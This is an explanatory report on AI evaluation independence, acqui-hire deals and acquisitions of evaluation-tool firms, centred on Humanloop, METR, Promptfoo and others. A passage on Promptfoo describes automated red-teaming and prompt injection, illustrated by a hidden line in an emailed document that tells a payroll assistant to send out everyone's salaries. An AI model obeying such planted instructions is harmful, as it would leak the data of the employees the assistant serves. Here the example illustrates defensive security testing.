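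These redactions can remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Its study of the speed of Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Anthropic announced the new access. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them.

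According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the missing details could hurt Anthropic commercially and help rival labs speed up their research. The argument has some force, since a faster race could be more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to which redaction. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

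### Who should pay the examiner?

Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, so one objection is that Accenture has reason to go easy on it. Accenture also installs Claude for clients, and a damning evaluation could hurt that business. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, and Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

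Anthropic replies that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. It also argues that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing that accountability. The lack of other funding explains why Anthropic is paying for now, but not why it chose a firm with such a large stake in Claude. That choice fits poorly with the standard Anthropic set out in October, that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

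METR shows that other funding is possible, at least on a small scale. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. It does use a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which labs meter the use of their models. It also needs the labs' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships with companies affected how METR designed the process, including an option for companies to leave the pilot silently.

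Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar gaps in AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum. The rules don't cover pending job offers, and they can't stop a lab from using the promise of future access to influence an evaluator.

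METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it will criticise a company it depends on for access. The evaluators' lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove a government examiner. Anthropic plans to suggest, by 15 December 2026, what governments could do to help pay for embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

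## Is the move part of a wider pattern?

Since 2024, large AI companies have hired teams from start-ups without buying the start-ups. Over the same period, bigger technology companies have bought several makers of evaluation tools. Humanloop's move took the form of a hiring deal, but Humanloop was a maker of evaluation tools like the companies that were bought.

### How the large hiring deals work

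In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays shareholders for their shares and gets the staff, software and contracts together. In the large AI hiring deals, the buyer recruits the people it wants and pays for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others. The start-up's ownership need not change, but the buyer's money can still reach its investors.

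Amazon's June 2024 deal with Adept, which built AI agents, is a well-documented example. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, reports that investors had put $414 million into Adept and would recover roughly that amount from Amazon's money. Adept itself would receive about $25 million. Albergotti thinks Amazon wanted only the staff and could have just offered them large bonuses. But researchers who may want to start another company have a reason not to leave their investors with a loss. Amazon also licensed Adept's models and data, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*.

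The companies left behind have fared differently. Character.AI kept running chatbots after Google hired its founders, but it stopped developing its own models, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The deal paid Character.AI's investors at a $2.5 billion valuation, Sisco (2025) writes in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*. Windsurf, which made a coding tool, had been negotiating a sale to OpenAI when Google hired its chief executive. Cognition, another AI coding company, then bought the remaining business, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*.

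The chipmaker Nvidia has made three such deals, the latest in August 2026 with Poolside, a developer of AI models. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Poolside's three founders are staying and that the company plans to pass the whole licence fee to its investors by the end of 2027. Poolside told the investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

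| Deal | Staff who moved | Licence | Reported money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Most of the team | Non-exclusive | $650 million in licence fees | Albergotti |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About two thirds | Non-exclusive | About $440 million to Adept and its investors | Albergotti |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | The two founders and 30 researchers, from a staff of about 130 | Non-exclusive | Investors paid at a $2.5 billion valuation | Sisco |
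| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About 40 | Non-exclusive | About $2.4 billion | Sacra |
| Anthropic and Humanloop, August 2025 | 10 to 15 | None reported | Not published | Sifted |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | Offers to 109 | Non-exclusive | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Dina |

Dividing these sums by the number of hires would give a misleading price per person. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* says the Windsurf figure covers several years of pay as well as the licence, while Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* describes all of it as licence fees.

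Humanloop's deal was much smaller than these. Adept had raised more than fifty times as much as Humanloop did in total, and Nvidia's fee to Poolside is about 750 times Humanloop's total funding. Humanloop also closed its product, while Adept, Character.AI and Poolside all kept some staff and a business. Microsoft's hiring of the founders of Haiper, a British video-generation start-up, may be a closer match in size. Sifted dates that hiring to March 2025.

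### When hiring a team counts as a merger

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's team counted as a merger. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, and the hires included co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The CMA opened its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September.

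The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. Its decision summary, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, explains that an enterprise is a business activity and need not be a separate legal company. Employees and their know-how can be an enterprise if they allow the activity to continue. The CMA considered the development team the core of any AI business because the technology goes out of date quickly unless somebody keeps developing it. It concluded that hiring a team with relevant know-how may count as a merger "even without further assets". Microsoft had also obtained access to Inflection's intellectual property, so the team could continue its product plans at Microsoft.

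A deal must also pass a size test, based on either turnover or share of supply. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbot sites, with Inflection contributing at most five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI let it influence OpenAI's policy. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi had few British users and wasn't gaining many, and rivals could easily copy its features.

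Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer quoted by Steptoe (2024), warned that a vast number of companies might now have to work out whether hiring employees was a merger. By the CMA's reasoning, even Anthropic's hiring of the Humanloop team could have counted as a merger, since most of a British team moved and took its know-how with it. But Anthropic didn't continue Humanloop's product, and Humanloop, which had raised $8 million, would probably have struggled to meet the size test. The CMA also has only four months to act after a deal becomes known, and Anthropic confirmed the hires in August 2025.

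American regulators have asked whether companies choose this kind of deal to avoid a merger review. The Federal Trade Commission sent questions to Amazon about Adept, and U.S. senators urged a full investigation. The Justice Department has looked into Google's deal with Character.AI, although Sisco noted in May 2025 that the department hadn't accused Google of wrongdoing. By September 2026 the department was also investigating Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters puts the price of that deal at $17 billion, and Dina at $20 billion.

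### The "empty shell" complaint

When the Humanloop team left, Edmund Humenberger, chief executive of Synbiotic EDA, complained that investors in AI start-ups "now own an empty shell". BusinessCloud quoted him and Jonathan Conway of Kanexa, who objected that such deals would make it harder for founders to raise money. "Empty shell" describes Humanloop better than Adept. Humanloop still owned its software after the hires, but it had lost most of its staff and was about to close its only major product.

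It is unclear whether Humanloop's investors lost money, because nobody has published what they received. No licence fee that could have repaid them has come to light, but Anthropic could easily have afforded the roughly $8 million needed to repay them. BusinessCloud found no evidence that the investors were unhappy. Y Combinator reposted the announcement, and David Grimm of Albion, another investor, congratulated the founders. This is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because investors who complain in public risk missing out on later deals, as Albergotti points out. Adept's investors had hoped for a large profit and only got their money back, but they didn't complain either.

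### Purchases of evaluation companies

Most of the companies that bought evaluation tools wanted to keep the product going. Snowflake (2024), CoreWeave (2025), ClickHouse (2026), OpenAI (2026) and Cisco each announced a purchase on their websites.

| Company | Buyer and date | What the buyer took on | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruEra | Snowflake, announced May 2024 | The platform, three co-founders and many staff | Snowflake planned to add it to its data service and promised to keep TruLens, TruEra's free tool, open source |
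| Weights & Biases | CoreWeave, completed May 2025 | The company | On sale under its own name after the purchase |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, announced January 2026 | The company and its whole team | On sale under its own name, with open code |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, announced March 2026 | The technology and team | OpenAI planned to build it into Frontier and continue the open-source project |
| Galileo | Cisco, announced April 2026 and since completed | The technology and team | Renamed Splunk Agent Observability |

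Of these buyers, only OpenAI is a leading developer of AI models. Snowflake stores and analyses companies' data, CoreWeave rents out computing power, ClickHouse makes a database, and Cisco owns Splunk, which monitors software. Anthropic's decision to take Humanloop's team but not its product is therefore unusual among deals for evaluation companies, though fairly common among deals for AI talent.

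### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo is the closest comparison, because its buyer, OpenAI, is Anthropic's main rival. Ian Webster started it as a spare-time project while leading language-model engineering at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that he found existing security scanners useless against a chatbot that promised customers things it had no authority to offer. The company he later founded around the tool with Michael D'Angelo raised about $23.5 million, three times as much as Humanloop. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, cites data that valued it at $86 million after its last funding round. OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid.

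Part of Promptfoo works much like Humanloop's offline evaluation. A developer lists prompts, expected outputs and scoring rules in a file, and the software runs the prompts on one or more models and scores the replies. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), it can also compare versions to catch regressions before a release, and developers can run it on their own computers.

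Promptfoo also attacks the application, which is called red-teaming. Its software sends messages to a customer's chatbot as a user or an attacker might. When an attack works, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to design a harder one. One target is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a payroll assistant might open an emailed document with a hidden line telling it to send out everyone's salaries. Humanloop's tests mainly checked whether an assistant answered ordinary customers well, so an assistant could pass all of them and still follow the hidden instruction.

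OpenAI wanted these tests for Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for building and running what it calls "AI coworkers". Frontier's agents can reach a company's databases and internal systems, so a successful attack could do real damage. OpenAI said it would build automated security tests into Frontier, connect them to developers' normal work, and keep records that companies could use to show what they had tested. Frontier's early customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm.

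OpenAI also promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence and to keep supporting existing customers. In July 2025 Promptfoo said that more than 125,000 developers used its tools and that over 30 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, ran its paid platform. OpenAI claimed in its announcement that over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, used Promptfoo. The difference may come from companies using the free version, which the earlier count excluded.

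Because Promptfoo's basic tool was already open source, OpenAI could have used that code without buying the company. The purchase also gave OpenAI the developers, the paid platform and the customer relationships. Anthropic got only people from Humanloop. OpenAI described its plans for Promptfoo in some detail, and they concern business customers. That makes a similar commercial motive at Anthropic more believable, but Anthropic may have had different plans.

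### Why bigger companies want these tools

The purchases best fit the idea that evaluation is becoming a feature of larger platforms. A company that already uses Splunk to watch for slow or crashing software may want to see on the same screen when an agent gives a wrong answer. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* quotes a company blog post making the case that monitoring must cover invented answers and bias as well as speed and errors. Futurum Group's *Cisco To Acquire Galileo* adds that Datadog and Dynatrace, which also sell monitoring software, have moved into the same business. ClickHouse, which sells a database, has a similar reason to own Langfuse, since traces are a large and fast-growing kind of data.

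This explains less about Humanloop. Anthropic later built testing commands into its own products, but it took over no platform.

A shortage of skilled staff explains Humanloop better, since staff were all that Anthropic said it had gained. It also fits the large hiring deals, where buyers paid hundreds of millions of dollars or more for particular researchers and a licence. Staff mattered in the purchases too. Snowflake named TruEra's three co-founders in its announcement, and ClickHouse welcomed Langfuse's whole team. But ClickHouse has kept selling Langfuse's product, which it would have little reason to do if it had wanted only engineers.

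Coding agents can write small test suites, and Anthropic's `build-eval` does so as a standard feature. Some people suspect that evaluation companies are selling their businesses because agents can now build such tools for free. But `build-eval` appeared a year after Humanloop closed, so it can't have caused the closure, and Humanloop didn't mention weak sales in its email to customers.

Other evaluation companies were selling well. Orrick's *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026) reports that Langfuse had more than 2,000 paying customers when it was sold. Orrick was Langfuse's law firm and had reason to flatter it, and a customer count doesn't show whether the company made a profit. Still, the figure is good evidence that people would pay for these tools. Customers may be paying for the parts that are tedious to build and maintain, such as storing millions of traces, controlling who can read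 them, and giving experts a decent page for reviewing them.

Some well-known evaluation companies took no part in these deals. In January 2026 Anthropic was still recommending Braintrust, Arize and LangChain's LangSmith to its customers, which suggests a market for stand-alone tools had survived the earlier purchases. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then and may yet take the simpler part of that market.

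### What customers risk when a model seller owns the test

Businesses often use evaluation tools to decide which model to buy, so a company that sells models has a financial interest in the results. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, so OpenAI was buying a tool that its rivals used.

If an evaluation tool uses its owner's model to grade answers, the scores could be biased toward the owner's models. Suppose a firm tests one model from the owner and one from a rival, and each answers 80% of the questions correctly. The grader wrongly passes 20% of the bad answers from the owner's model, perhaps because it favors their style, but only 5% of the rival's. The scores will then be 84% and 81%, and the firm will see a lead that doesn't exist. This could happen unintentionally if the owner made its own model the default grader and few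 customers changed the setting. None of the purchases described here has produced a documented case of such bias.

Weaker support for rival models is easier to see because customers can check which models a tool works with. The limits of Anthropic's `build-eval` are only a partial example, because Anthropic designed it for Claude from the start. A clearer case would be a neutral tool that dropped support for rival models after a model seller bought it. So far, no public evidence shows that Promptfoo has done this.

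Test data can also be sensitive. A firm's test cases may contain real customer conversations, and they show what the firm plans to build and where its current model fails. A model seller could learn a lot from this, particularly about a competing lab. Running the tool on the firm's own computers removes much of the risk, though every test still sends its prompt to the model's seller. There is no documented case of misuse in these deals.

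Humanloop's customers have already faced the risk that their evaluation tool would close. With 25 days left before the platform shut down, its rival Weights & Biases (2025) warned them that they would lose access to their prompt workflows, evaluations and logs, and offered to have them fully running on its own product "in weeks". Weights & Biases was trying to win their business and wrongly said that Anthropic had acquired Humanloop, but the deadline was real. Humanloop closed because its staff left, and Anthropic never owned the platform, so choosing a tool that no model seller owns wouldn't have protected these customers.

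Promptfoo, Langfuse and TruLens have open code, which gives customers some protection against closure because they can keep running their copy after the owner stops supporting it. Somebody still has to fix faults and add support for new models, and Promptfoo's 248 outside and in-house contributors might stop contributing if OpenAI put its best new features only into Frontier. Clemens, Marc and Max (2026) promised in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* that Langfuse's plans and its commitment to open source would stay the same, but a new owner can change its mind about future versions.

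Customers of a closed platform can protect themselves by regularly exporting their test cases, graders and expert scores in a format that other software can read. Logs are bulky and soon go out of date, but a set of 200 well-chosen payroll questions with checked answers would take months to replace.

To guard against bias, a firm can use a judge model from a supplier whose products aren't being compared. In the example above, a judge that passed 10% of each model's bad answers would score both models at 82%. The scores would be slightly too high, but the firm would no longer see a false lead.
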